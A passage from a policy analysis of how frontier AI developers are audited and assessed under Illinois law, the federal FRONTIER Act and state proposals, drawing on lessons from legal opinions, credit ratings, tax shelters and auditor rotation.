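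California and New York regulate the same developers but do not require an audit like Illinois's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper reports that Virginia has asked its officials to study whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work there. California's new scheme for designating IVOs is a separate measure.

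### The two assessments in the federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill whose text dates from July 2026, copies much of the Illinois audit and adds an assessment by licensed IVOs.

| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers of the largest models | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
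| Main question | Did the developer substantially comply with the framework section of the act? | Did it substantially comply with its own framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
| Who pays | The developer may | The developer may | Not stated |
| Independence | No financial interest either way; fee cannot depend on the result | The same | Independence from the AI industry, under regulations to be written |
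| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill |

In the federal compliance audit, the auditor answers a slightly narrower question than in Illinois but has better access. Illinois promises all necessary "materials", while the federal text also lists personnel and systems. After the dispute over Korbak, an explicit right to speak to personnel looks more valuable than it might have a year ago. However, the federal text does not specify what an employee may tell the auditor without fear of dismissal.

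Unlike the Illinois auditor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The bill defines protection as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is the right subject for an assessment, but it requires a great deal of judgement. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a very small chance that the same model helps someone start an epidemic, with no reliable estimate of either. Two careful assessors could easily reach opposite conclusions, which leaves plenty of room for bias towards the client.

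The bill partly addresses the problem. To get a licence, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who would also write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding. How strict this is will depend on regulations that do not exist yet. An organisation that owns no AI shares but earns nearly all its income from three or four developers might or might not count as independent. The section on IVOs does not say who pays, though a developer that must "retain" an IVO will presumably pay for it. The section also does not repeat the ban on fees that depend on the result, so the regulations would need to cover fees too.

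An IVO would have to report at least every six months, and its lead partner would have to sign a statement that the report omits nothing material. The IVO would also have to disclose in the report any serious limit on its access or scope, which should make narrow scoping easier to spot. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad one. The bill also provides for revoking an IVO's licence and shields licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

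The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, in effect a back-check. If officials ordered these unpredictably, an IVO that was lenient with a client would risk being contradicted by the next IVO. But the bill lets officials require either the developer to obtain the new assessment or an IVO to prepare it, and does not say that a different IVO must do the work. The original assessor could therefore end up checking its own conclusion.

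The largest developers would have a year to comply after the government first licensed an IVO with capacity to take on a client. If only one or two organisations had a licence by then, developers would have little opportunity for opinion shopping. Government auditors would have to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and what was limiting a "competitive and robust" market. More competition would also make opinion shopping easier, as in Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies.

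## Would liability make assessors refuse?

The threat of lawsuits probably makes wealthy assessors refuse more often, including for some safe products. It has much less effect on assessors with few assets, and a client that shops around needs to find only one of them. Lawmakers can also remove the legal protection that a favourable opinion gives the client, which reduces the demand for convenient opinions whoever writes them.

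### To whom a lawyer owes care

American courts long held that a lawyer who wrote a careless opinion was liable only to the client. *Tax Opinions and Nonopinions* (Wood, 2007) describes a Supreme Court case in which a bank made a loan because a lawyer had certified that a landowner held good title. Ownership had already passed to someone else, but the bank lost its suit because it had no contract with the lawyer.

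Courts gradually let some outsiders sue lawyers. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out the modern rule in its *Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers*, which courts often follow. Under section 51, a lawyer owes a duty of care to an outsider who relies on the lawyer's opinion at the invitation of the lawyer, or of the client with the lawyer's acquiescence. The duty does not extend to anyone the law regards as too remote from the lawyer. Section 95 applies this duty to evaluations that a lawyer prepares for outsiders on a client's behalf.

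A lawyer who lies about his own work is easy to hold liable. In the *Greycas* case, which Wood recounts, a lawyer wrote to a lender that he had searched the records and found no other claims on his brother-in-law's farm equipment. He had not searched, and the court held him liable because he wrote the letter to influence the lender.

Other cases depended on exactly what the letter promised. In *Prudential v. Dewey Ballantine* (1992), a mortgage document recorded a debt of $92,885,000 as $92,885. New York's highest court held that the borrower's lawyers owed Prudential, the lender, a duty of care because they had addressed an opinion letter to it at their client's direction. Prudential still lost, because the letter confirmed that the documents were legally binding but gave no assurance about the amount.

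In *Dean Foods v. Pappathanasi* (2004), a law firm told the buyer of a dairy company that it knew of no government investigation of the company, although some of the firm's lawyers knew about a grand jury inquiry. A Massachusetts court measured the firm's work against customary practice for closing opinions and found it liable. In *Fortress v. Dechert* (2011), a lender lost money on a $50 million loan that a fraudster obtained with forged documents. The law firm Dechert had given an opinion that the loan documents were binding. A New York appeals court dismissed the lender's claim against Dechert because the firm had made clear in its opinion letter that it assumed the signatures were genuine and had not checked the facts.

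An assessor that fears a lawsuit can protect itself by signing a narrower letter instead of refusing the client. Liability may therefore lead to more caveats as well as more refusals, and clients will often accept the caveats if readers see only a headline.

The law puts some limit on how far disclaimers protect a firm that gives an opinion. Wood describes a case in which the law firm Arvey, Hodes, Costello & Burman addressed three tax opinions to its client alone, warned others not to rely on them, and assumed the client's account of its trading programme was true. The firm knew that the client was showing the letters to investors. The court let an investor's claim go ahead, because a firm with good reason to know that the facts are wrong cannot escape liability by noting that the client supplied them. A dissenting judge thought nobody could reasonably rely on letters with so many warnings.

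### Could the victim of an AI failure sue the assessor?

A hospital that buys a model after reading an assessor's report could argue that the assessor invited it to rely on the report. It would also have to show that it did rely on it. Wood contrasts two investors, one who won after spending "an hour or two" with the offering documents and one who lost because he had bought before seeing the relevant opinion.

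Someone injured in an attack that used the model will usually not have read the assessor's report. A different rule, in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, may help them. An assessor that undertakes safety work for a developer can owe a duty of care to strangers if its carelessness leads to physical injury, for instance because the developer relied on its report when deciding to release the model. The rule does not cover purely financial losses.

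The victim must also show that a competent assessor would have found the problem. The judge in *Dean Foods* could consult customary practice, which AI assessors do not yet have. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings. An assessor that missed an unusual kind of misuse can say, often truthfully, that its competitors would have missed it too.

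### What one client is worth

Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. Refusing to sign would lose the client and cost the assessor $500,000. Suppose also that a false pass leads to proven fault 1% of the time. The expected liability exceeds the lost profit only if the assessor would have to pay more than $500,000 / 0.01, or $50 million, when fault is proven. If victims could prove fault 10% of the time, the threshold would be $5 million.

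If a court awards $50 million against an assessor that owns $2 million, the victims will not collect the full award. At a 1% chance of proven fault, the assessor's expected loss is $20,000 of its assets, while the client it keeps by signing off is worth $500,000. Bankruptcy would also cost it the profits from its other clients, so the deterrent is somewhat larger than $20,000.

This matters for AI because many of the best assessors are small. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do the best independent testing, and that they have to bargain with developers for access. Big damages would frighten a large accounting or testing firm much more than these groups, but such a firm may know less about frontier models.

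Insurance makes more money available to victims, but it can weaken liability's deterrent effect. An assessor with a $50 million policy and a premium fixed for the year pays little more if it issues another false pass. The insurer can restore some of the deterrent by requiring a minimum amount of testing or by charging careless assessors more. But it has to be able to tell careful assessors from careless ones, and there have been few AI claims to learn from. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock, 2025) advises a California policy group that insurance complements clear liability and cannot replace it.

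### Negligence, strict liability or fines

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how to make gatekeepers refuse. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Kraakman says it makes sense to hold them liable when penalties on the wrongdoer have failed and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse. The law must also be able to make gatekeepers detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, and they must be able to prevent it reliably even if the wrongdoer can turn to other gatekeepers.

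Opinion shopping undermines the last of these conditions. In the earlier worked example, with 70 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones, each assessor passed 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. If liability made all five assessors stricter, so that they passed 70% and 5%, a developer that could try all five would still get a pass for about 23% of unsafe systems, down from 67%. A system with a published pass would have a 91% chance of being safe. That is about the same as after a single assessment under the old standard, although slightly more unsafe systems would get through.

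If one of the five has nothing to lose and passes 60% of unsafe systems, the share of unsafe systems that get through returns to about 67%, and the chance that a passed system is safe falls back to 78%. Each of the four strict assessors also refuses 30% of safe systems instead of 10%, so honest developers need more attempts.

To hold a professional liable, a victim must usually prove negligence. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), proposed strict liability for the gatekeepers of securities offerings, who would pay part of the damages for a client's fraud even if they had not been careless. They could limit their share by contract, but only down to a legal minimum. Courts would no longer need to investigate, at length and great expense, how well the gatekeeper had checked.

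Coffee accepts much of this reasoning in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004) but worries that unlimited strict liability could bankrupt an industry with only a few large firms. He proposes capping liability at a multiple of the highest annual revenue that the gatekeeper recently received from the client. The cap would protect the gatekeeper from ruin and tie the penalty to the income that gave it a reason to go easy on the client.

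As the numbers above show, it is hard to choose what multiple of revenue to set as the liability cap. Say the client pays a fee of $400,000 a year, and strict liability raises the chance of having to pay after a false pass from 1% to 5%. Liability must then exceed $10 million to outweigh the fee. If that fee is the assessor's only revenue, a cap of ten times annual revenue is $4 million, and the cap would have to be more than 25 times revenue to be high enough. For a failure that kills thousands of people, any cap an assessor could survive would leave most of the damage uncompensated.

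A regulator can impose a fine without waiting for a victim. This suits AI better, since many bad assessments will never cause visible harm, but the size of the fine matters. Wood explains that until 2004, advisers who broke the American tax authority's rules of practice could only be censured, suspended or disbarred from practising before it. Congress then authorised fines, but limited them to the income the adviser earned from the misconduct. If the chance of detection is 20%, an adviser who charges $1 million for a bad opinion expects to pay at most $200,000. The law firms Jenkens & Gilchrist and Sidley Austin paid much larger penalties over tax shelters in 2007, under other provisions.

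### When the rating agencies refused

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, came close to testing whether liability would make assessors refuse. Before then, issuers of public bonds could quote credit ratings in their offering documents without exposing the rating agencies to the liability that auditors and other experts bear. The Act repealed that exemption, so issuers needed an agency's consent to include its rating. If the rating proved materially misleading, investors could sue the agency, which would have to prove that it had investigated reasonably.

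Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch kept rating bonds but withheld their consent for issuers to include the ratings in the documents. This mattered most for bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, because another SEC rule required those bonds' documents to disclose the ratings. Issuers could not comply, so public sales of these bonds stopped.

Ford Motor Credit asked the SEC for relief. The SEC's staff replied on 22 July that for six months it would not recommend action against issuers that left the ratings out. In November it extended the relief indefinitely.

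Liability made the rating agencies refuse good and bad bonds alike. They earned a modest fee on each deal and might have been liable for a large part of the investors' losses. They also had leverage, because there were only three large agencies and the government wanted the market open. A regulator of AI assessors could face the same problem if the law requires an attestation and every qualified assessor declines to give one.

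The episode does not prove that expert liability always drives assessors away. Auditors have faced it under the same law since the 1930s and still consent to the use of their reports. They charge for the risk and have standards that a court can use to judge their work. The agencies may also have guessed that the regulator would give way.

Dodd-Frank increased the agencies' liability in other ways, and researchers have studied how ratings changed afterward. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the act, corporate bond ratings were lower and produced more false warnings, and downgrades gave investors less information. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being more pessimistic in general. An AI assessor that did the same would block some unsafe models, but developers and customers would learn to ignore its warnings.

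### Taking away the client's shield

Congress also targeted the buyers of tax opinions. A taxpayer who owes extra tax after an audit can often avoid a penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, usually with professional advice as evidence. Buyers of tax shelters wanted opinion letters for this protection.

Under the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, a taxpayer who buys a type of deal that must be reported to the tax authority can no longer rely on an opinion from an adviser who helped to organise or sell the deal, who took money for the deal from a promoter, or whose fee depended on the tax savings. In 2010 Congress ruled out any opinion, even one from an independent adviser, as a defence for deals that lack economic substance. These are deals that do not change the taxpayer's position in any meaningful way apart from tax, or that have no substantial purpose besides tax. The penalty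 is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

*Canal Corp. v. Commissioner*, also from 2010, shows that judges could already reject a taxpayer's reliance on a conflicted opinion. A company called Chesapeake had disposed of its tissue business through a joint venture designed to postpone the tax. PricewaterhouseCoopers helped structure the deal, then charged a flat $800,000 for an opinion that it "should" work. The Tax Court thought the firm would not have earned that fee for a weaker opinion. The only version in evidence was an incomplete draft full of typing errors. The court held that Chesapeake could not reasonably rely on the opinion and upheld a penalty of about $36.7 million.

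The court reached this result under the older rules because the deal dated from 1999. The reforms left buyers in later cases less room to argue. Before the reforms, a letter from a famous firm was worth paying for even if there was only a slim chance that a judge would accept it.

Suppose a shelter saves $10 million of tax, the chance of an audit that defeats it is 10%, and the penalty is 40% of the tax saved. The buyer's expected penalty is $400,000, so an opinion that reliably removes the penalty is worth up to that much. If the opinion no longer counts, it is worth nothing as protection, even if the lawyer who wrote it is bankrupt, lives abroad or honestly believes it. Punishing individual writers leaves the demand in place, and the buyer moves to another writer.

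But the shelter itself still looks profitable on these figures, because the buyer pays the tax and the penalty one time in ten and keeps $10 million the other nine times. Removing the letter's protection destroys the market for the letter but may not stop people from using the shelter.

The history fits this distinction, but we cannot tell from it how much each measure achieved. The trade in mass-marketed shelters shrank in the mid-2000s, when the tax authority was also demanding disclosure, prosecutors were pursuing promoters, and courts were rejecting the deals. A later abuse is a reason for caution. In 2006 Congress removed the good-faith defence for gross overvaluations of donated property, yet deals that relied on such overvaluations spread widely in the following decade. Investors bought shares in partnerships that owned land, appraisers valued the land far above its purchase price,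 and the partnerships claimed large deductions for giving up the right to develop it. Buyers apparently expected the tax authority not to pursue them.

Removing the shield probably reduced the value of a convenient opinion more than punishing the writers did. Neither can do much if an audit is very unlikely.

### The federal bill protects the assessor

Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would make a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) immune from all federal and state claims, whether by victims or by the developer, for loss caused by the catastrophic risks of a model it had assessed.

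The text from the U.S. House of Representatives makes one exception, which lets a person who suffers serious physical injury, or the family of someone who dies, sue for wilful misconduct. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. If the IVO promptly moves to dismiss the case, the plaintiff cannot demand documents from it until the court has considered that motion.

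Suppose an IVO knows that a model can break into electricity networks and passes it anyway to keep the developer as a client. An attacker then uses the model to cause $20 billion of damage, but nobody is hurt. No one could recover that loss from the IVO, because the exception does not cover property. If people had died, their families would still have to show that wanting to keep a client was a "wrongful purpose".

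The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its section on IVOs sets fines only for violations by developers. General laws against lying to federal officials might still apply. The earlier discussion draft already had a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions the ban on misrepresentation but not the immunity.

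There is a serious case for shielding IVOs from liability. The first ones would have few assets, and a single catastrophe could cost more than all of them are worth together. Insurers might not sell them cover at a price they could afford. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has criticised the bill, expects the private assurance market to take years to set up. Unlimited liability would delay it further. Assessors might also decline the work, as the rating agencies did, or call every model too dangerous. The developer, which made the model and usually has far more money, keeps its ordinary liability under the bill.

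These reasons support a limit on liability better than they support near-total immunity. For example, Montana's *Liability limits for independent review organization* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) shields the independent organisations that carry out external reviews in health insurance, except in cases of bad faith or gross negligence. Congress could make the same exception for IVOs, or adopt a cap like Coffee's. Either would let an assessor survive an honest mistake without protecting one that hardly tested the model.

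### Losing the licence instead

The bill relies on the IVO's licence to replace the pressure that lawsuits would have provided. King defends this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, arguing that an IVO would want a good reputation and would know it could lose its licence for biased or shoddy work.

The rule on revocation is stricter than most negligence law because it requires no proof of carelessness. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models the IVO verified do not achieve acceptable protection against catastrophe. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry out that remedy.

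No one needs to be harmed first, either. It could be enough for a back-check to find that a safeguard the IVO had approved was useless. This avoids the greatest weakness of lawsuits in this field, which is that the disaster may never come or may come only once.

The deterrent still depends on how much the licence is worth. As in the earlier model of auditors, an IVO with *N* equally valuable clients does better to refuse only if the chance of losing its licence exceeds 1/*N*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Even an IVO that worked for all five would do better to refuse only if it expected a more than 20% chance of losing its licence, and one with two clients would need to expect more than 50%.

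An official might struggle to make that threat believable. Revoking one of only two licences would leave developers without an assessor they are legally required to have. Similarly, the agencies' refusal left Ford unable to publish the ratings that the SEC's rule required. The official could delay the finding or decide that the protection had been barely acceptable. A suspension or a fine for a smaller lapse would be easier to impose, and the bill allows for regulations on corrective action short of revocation.

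The exception for problems already reported may also encourage long reports. An IVO that lists forty weaknesses and recommends a remedy for each has a better defence if one of them later proves serious. Readers would then struggle to find the few that should stop a release. The bill should limit this by requiring the IVO to give a separate opinion on whether the developer's response is adequate.

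ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes that the Center for Data Innovation called the structure of the June draft a step in the right direction and asked its sponsors to sharpen IVO accountability. Oddly, the July bill still gives IVOs almost complete immunity when they judge whether a developer's framework is good enough, but none to the auditors who check whether the developer followed it, even though the IVO's opinion is harder to reach and more consequential.

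### What a verified developer gains in court

The federal bill gives the developer no safe harbour for passing an assessment, though some state proposals do. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a campaign by Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, for voluntary certification that would give companies some immunity from claims over harm if they could prove they followed safety standards. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, but that safe harbour failed.

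Supporters argue that a voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join. In Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, government sets safety goals, private experts work out how to measure them, and developers that meet the goals earn a "gold standard" seal. Legal protection could persuade a developer to accept tests that no law requires. It also gives a careful company some certainty, since a jury looking back at a disaster may think every missed warning was obvious.

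In the liability section of the Institute for Law & AI's comments, Weil and Arnold call safe harbours that limit ordinary injury claims a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or has found robust ways to reduce them. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for other rules. The history of tax opinions raises another objection to safe harbours. If a certificate removes liability, a developer will most want one for the model it has most reason to worry about, and will have reason to look for the verifier most likely to grant it.

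Connecticut's lawmakers considered a weaker form of protection. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, analyses a bill as the state Senate had amended it by 22 April 2026. The amendment dropped a "safe harbor program" and added a pilot scheme, from July 2027 to June 2030, in which the state could approve up to five verification organisations.

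A verified developer could show its verification to the court in a private suit over personal injury or property damage, but only if the suit concerned a risk that the verification covered. The court would decide how much weight to give it. The developer could not use it if it had acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. It also could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

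The state could withdraw a verifier's approval if a verified model caused the kind of harm the scheme was supposed to prevent and the harm revealed a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. This is more lenient than the federal rule because the official does not have to act, and a bad outcome alone is not enough. This ground applies only after harm occurs, but other grounds, such as a misleading process, do not require harm.

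This is better than a full safe harbour because the certificate helps a developer that took care, while a court can give little weight to a poorly supported one. But each verifier would propose its own definition of acceptable risk, so a developer could compare up to five standards before choosing. The listed exceptions do not mention a developer that another verifier had already turned down. A verifier could partly close this gap by asking every applicant about earlier refusals, since a developer that lied would risk losing the use of its certificate in court.

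## Would compulsory rotation of assessors help?

Rotation would probably help a little, but a badly chosen rule could do harm. Replacing the person who leads an assessment every few years looks cheap and mildly useful. Requiring the developer to change firms is riskier, because few organisations can do the work and auditors tend to do worse in their first years with a client. A fixed term during which the developer cannot dismiss its assessor does more to weaken the threat to leave, but it makes the original choice of assessor more important.

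### What happens to the threat to leave

The assessor in an earlier example made $100,000 a year from a client it expected to keep for five years, so refusing to sign would cost it $500,000. Partner rotation keeps the same firm but replaces the partner, the senior accountant who leads the audit and signs the report. The firm would still lose $500,000 by refusing, because the client can still take its business elsewhere. But the new partner did not approve last year's report and has no old friendship with the client's managers to protect.

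Firm rotation limits how long a client can keep the same firm. Under a three-year limit, refusing to sign off would cost the assessor $200,000 at the end of its first year, $100,000 at the end of its second and nothing at the end of its third, when the client has to leave anyway. A competitor will also soon review its work. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* quotes a 2011 paper by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors. The PCAOB paper includes the argument that Arthur Andersen would have had a "very different kind of relationship" with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a rival would take over in 1997.

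Theorists disagree about whether compulsory rotation helps. Of the models that Cameran and her co-authors review, one predicts that auditors become stricter as their term limit approaches, while another predicts that they plan their weakest work for the final period. In a third, rotation makes it less likely that anyone will catch an auditor who kept quiet about a problem.

With a fixed term, the client cannot threaten to leave until the term ends. The chapter *Appointment and Dismissal* of a 2006 European directive allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include disagreements over accounting or audit procedures. The company and the auditor must both explain any dismissal or resignation to the authorities. If the term is renewable, the client can threaten to leave again as renewal approaches. Even a client that cannot dismiss its assessor can be slow to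 hand over documents, and it has a strong reason to look for a lenient assessor at the start.

Both kinds of rotation give companies new chances to shop for opinions. A company that dismisses its auditor invites questions, but it can interview several firms without surprising anyone when its auditor has reached the limit. The European Union's audit regulation lets the company invite whichever firms it likes and negotiate with them directly. The company must set its selection criteria in advance, and its audit committee must normally recommend at least two candidates and justify its preference. These rules would not stop a finance director from privately asking each candidate how it would treat a disputed item.

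Partner rotation has a similar weakness if the old partner can return after a break. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that former partners returned more often to clients whose accounts had larger corrections just before the break ended. The returning partners tended to treat those clients more favourably.

### New partner, same firm

American companies must change their lead audit partner every five years. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes research on 2,385 of these changes between 2008 and 2014, among 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms. On average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served, except that companies announced more corrections to published accounts in the first two years after a change. That could mean new partners were finding their predecessors' mistakes or making their own.

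Evidence from China is more encouraging. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used records of the adjustments auditors made to companies' accounts, which show the auditors' work more directly than the finished accounts do. They found better audits in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. Departing partners may take more care because they expect a colleague to check their files, and new partners may notice problems their predecessors missed.

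*Mandatory audit partner rotation* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) also found that audits of 273 Chinese listed companies improved over the three years after a change of partner. The improvement was largest in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. Where a few large firms dominated the market, partner rotation did not improve audits. This suggests that rotation may not help much in AI, where assessors are scarce, although those audit firms were much larger than most AI assessors.

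*Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014), an American study, instead found that financial reporting was worse in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially for larger clients. Outside the four largest audit firms, the difficulties lasted at least three years. Small offices and offices without expertise in the client's industry also seemed to struggle more. AI assessors share only the first of these handicaps, because they are small but highly specialised.

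These results are mixed, but the worst is a temporary drop in quality. Changing the partner also leaves the firm's methods, files and junior staff in place, which limits both the drawbacks and the benefits.

### New firm

Italy passed a rule in 1975 requiring companies to rotate audit firms, and it took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. A company appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, after which it had to change firms. Most companies kept their auditor for the full nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta could therefore compare the first two terms, when an auditor could hope for renewal, with the third, when it could not.

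They looked at working capital, which is mainly unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, less short-term debts to suppliers and others. Suppose a company had €20 million of it last year on sales of €100 million. If sales rise to €110 million, one would expect about €22 million. If the company reports €25 million, the extra €3 million is abnormal. It may be genuine, or the company may be counting bills that customers will never pay, which makes its profit look higher than it is.

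Across 171 companies between 1985 and 2004, this abnormal amount was lower in the auditor's final term than in its first by an average of 1.2% of sales. Auditors apparently became stricter once they had no renewal to hope for. They also knew the client better by then, but gradual learning does not easily explain why a simple comparison found no significant difference between the first two terms. The difference between the second and final terms was only marginally significant. Stricter accounts are also not necessarily more accurate, just as the rating agencies' greater pessimism after the Dodd-Frank Act did not make their ratings more accurate.

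The best available evidence for a fixed, non-renewable term is indirect. It comes from Italy, which replaced three renewable terms with a single nine-year term in 2006.

Some of the best evidence against changing firms often comes from the same country. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that earnings figures were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later. New auditors charged 16% less than normal even though they worked 17% more hours in the first year. They later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount, and departing auditors charged 7% more in their final year. The discount looks like the low opening bid in DeAngelo's theory, which gives an auditor a reason to keep the client.

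Suspensions were also more common early on. About 58% of those that Italy's stock market regulator imposed on audit partners involved auditors in their first three years with a client, although those years made up 39% of the company accounts in the sample above. Cutting the limit on an auditor's service from nine years to three would raise the share that falls in this weak early period from a third to 100%.

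Rotation did not reduce the dominance of the largest firms either. After about two decades of it, they still audited more than 90% of Italian listed companies. To help smaller firms, the European regulation forbids tenders that exclude those with less than 15% of the national market. It limits a firm to ten years auditing the same company. A member state may shorten that limit, or extend it to 20 years if the company holds a public tender or 24 if it hires two or more firms to audit it jointly. A regulator can allow two more years in exceptional cases. Once the firm reaches its limit, neither it nor the other European members of its network may audit the company for four years. Partners must step down after seven years and wait three before returning.

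In the United States, by contrast, the PCAOB decided against adding firm rotation to partner rotation, after asking for comments in 2011 and holding hearings in 2012 (Pettinicchio 2020, *Empirical evidence*). *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio 2015), a survey of several countries, found that research had not shown the benefits of firm rotation to outweigh the costs. *Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio 2026) concludes that changing firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality, and that changing partners may be the more balanced solution.

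### The price of starting again in AI

One theoretical paper in the Italian study's review recommends firm rotation only in thin markets, where each auditor depends heavily on a few clients. AI assurance fits that description very well, so the temptation that rotation is meant to reduce is unusually strong. But the market also has unusually few assessors to rotate in, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found that even partner rotation had no effect in markets with few auditors.

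A new assessor has to learn how the developer trains its models, which versions it runs internally, where it keeps its records and which engineers know why a safeguard was changed. If that takes six months, it takes up a sixth of each engagement under a three-year limit, compared with an eighteenth under a nine-year limit. Staff who test whether a model can help someone build biological or nuclear weapons may also need security clearance, which can take many months.

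The outgoing assessor could shorten this by briefing its successor. The European regulation requires departing auditors to give the new firm access to certain earlier reports. An AI assessor might need the developer's permission to do the same if it works under terms like those in OpenAI's published excerpts, which treat the assessor's own work product as confidential.

Better assessments would make changing firms even more expensive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine periodic deep reviews with reviews after major releases and continuous automated monitoring, because an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An assessor that does all this needs tools inside the developer's systems and staff who can notice changes since earlier reviews. The highest level of assurance they describe, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer,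 would presumably take longer to reach than most engagements last today.

Partner rotation costs much less, but it may not achieve much in a small organisation. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people. If its leader stepped down after a few years, the replacement might well be a colleague who had worked on every previous report.

### Four assessors and five developers

Suppose four organisations can assess the most capable models well, five developers need an assessor, and no assessor may serve the same developer for more than three years at a time.

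If assessors can take more than one client, every developer can find an assessor. Each developer has three candidates at its first change. If the departing assessor must stay away for four years, as in Europe, the developer has only two candidates at each later change, because the assessor that left three years earlier cannot return yet. The developer can still shop between those two. In the earlier worked example, the share of unsafe systems that passed rose from 20% to 36% when the developer could try two assessors instead of one. The effect would be similar here if the developer could learn before the appointment how each candidate would judge its system.

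Even in its final year, the assessor has some reason to keep the client happy. An assessor that leaves after year three can compete for the work again at the end of year nine, when it will be one of two candidates. If it has an even chance, staying on good terms is worth half of three years' profit, or $150,000 in the earlier example. It may also want work from the other four developers, who will hear whether it was difficult.

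A regulator might forbid assessors to serve two developers at once, to protect trade secrets or to keep one assessor's blind spot from affecting several companies. One developer would then always be without an assessor. If the developers took turns, each would have none for three years out of every fifteen.

A fifth assessor would solve the problem only if all five developers changed assessors on the same day, which would leave every assessor new to its client. If the terms ended at different times, the only assessor free when a developer had to change would be the one it was leaving. A sixth assessor would make staggered terms possible, but each developer would then have only one candidate, which would prevent opinion shopping but also any competition on price or quality.

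The ban on sharing would also leave each assessor with only one client of this kind. By DeAngelo's reasoning, this is when an assessor would find it hardest to refuse to sign off. A regulator that wanted such a ban would need to stop developers from dismissing their assessors during the term.

For this market, a single term of perhaps six years looks better than a three-year limit on each firm, provided the developer cannot dismiss the assessor over a disagreement and a new lead assessor takes over halfway through. The assessor would have time to recover the cost of learning the developer's systems, and the second lead would examine the first one's judgements. A lenient assessor could still be secure for six years, so the law would need a way to remove one that does poor work. The European directive lets regulators, and shareholders with at least 5% of the company, ask a court to dismiss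 an auditor on proper grounds.

### Rotation in AI laws and bills

The Illinois act's rules on auditor independence cover financial interests and fees, not length of service. The FRONTIER Act's sections on regulations, audits and IVOs contain no rotation rule or fixed term either. The U.S. House text requires the largest developers to retain an IVO for "ongoing assessment", which suggests a long relationship. A developer that dismissed its IVO would need a replacement quickly, because going without one could cost it up to $1 million a day, but it could arrange the replacement before the dismissal.

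The Under Secretary of Commerce might be able to add rotation by regulation. The bill calls for rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest, including checks on their personnel and leadership, and allows other rules reasonably necessary to run the licensing system. These powers would easily cover a limit on how long one person may lead an assessment. It is less certain that they would cover a limit on how long an IVO may assess the same developer, because that would also restrict which licensed IVO the developer could hire. Both powers concern IVOs, so neither would obviously cover the bill's separate compliance auditors.

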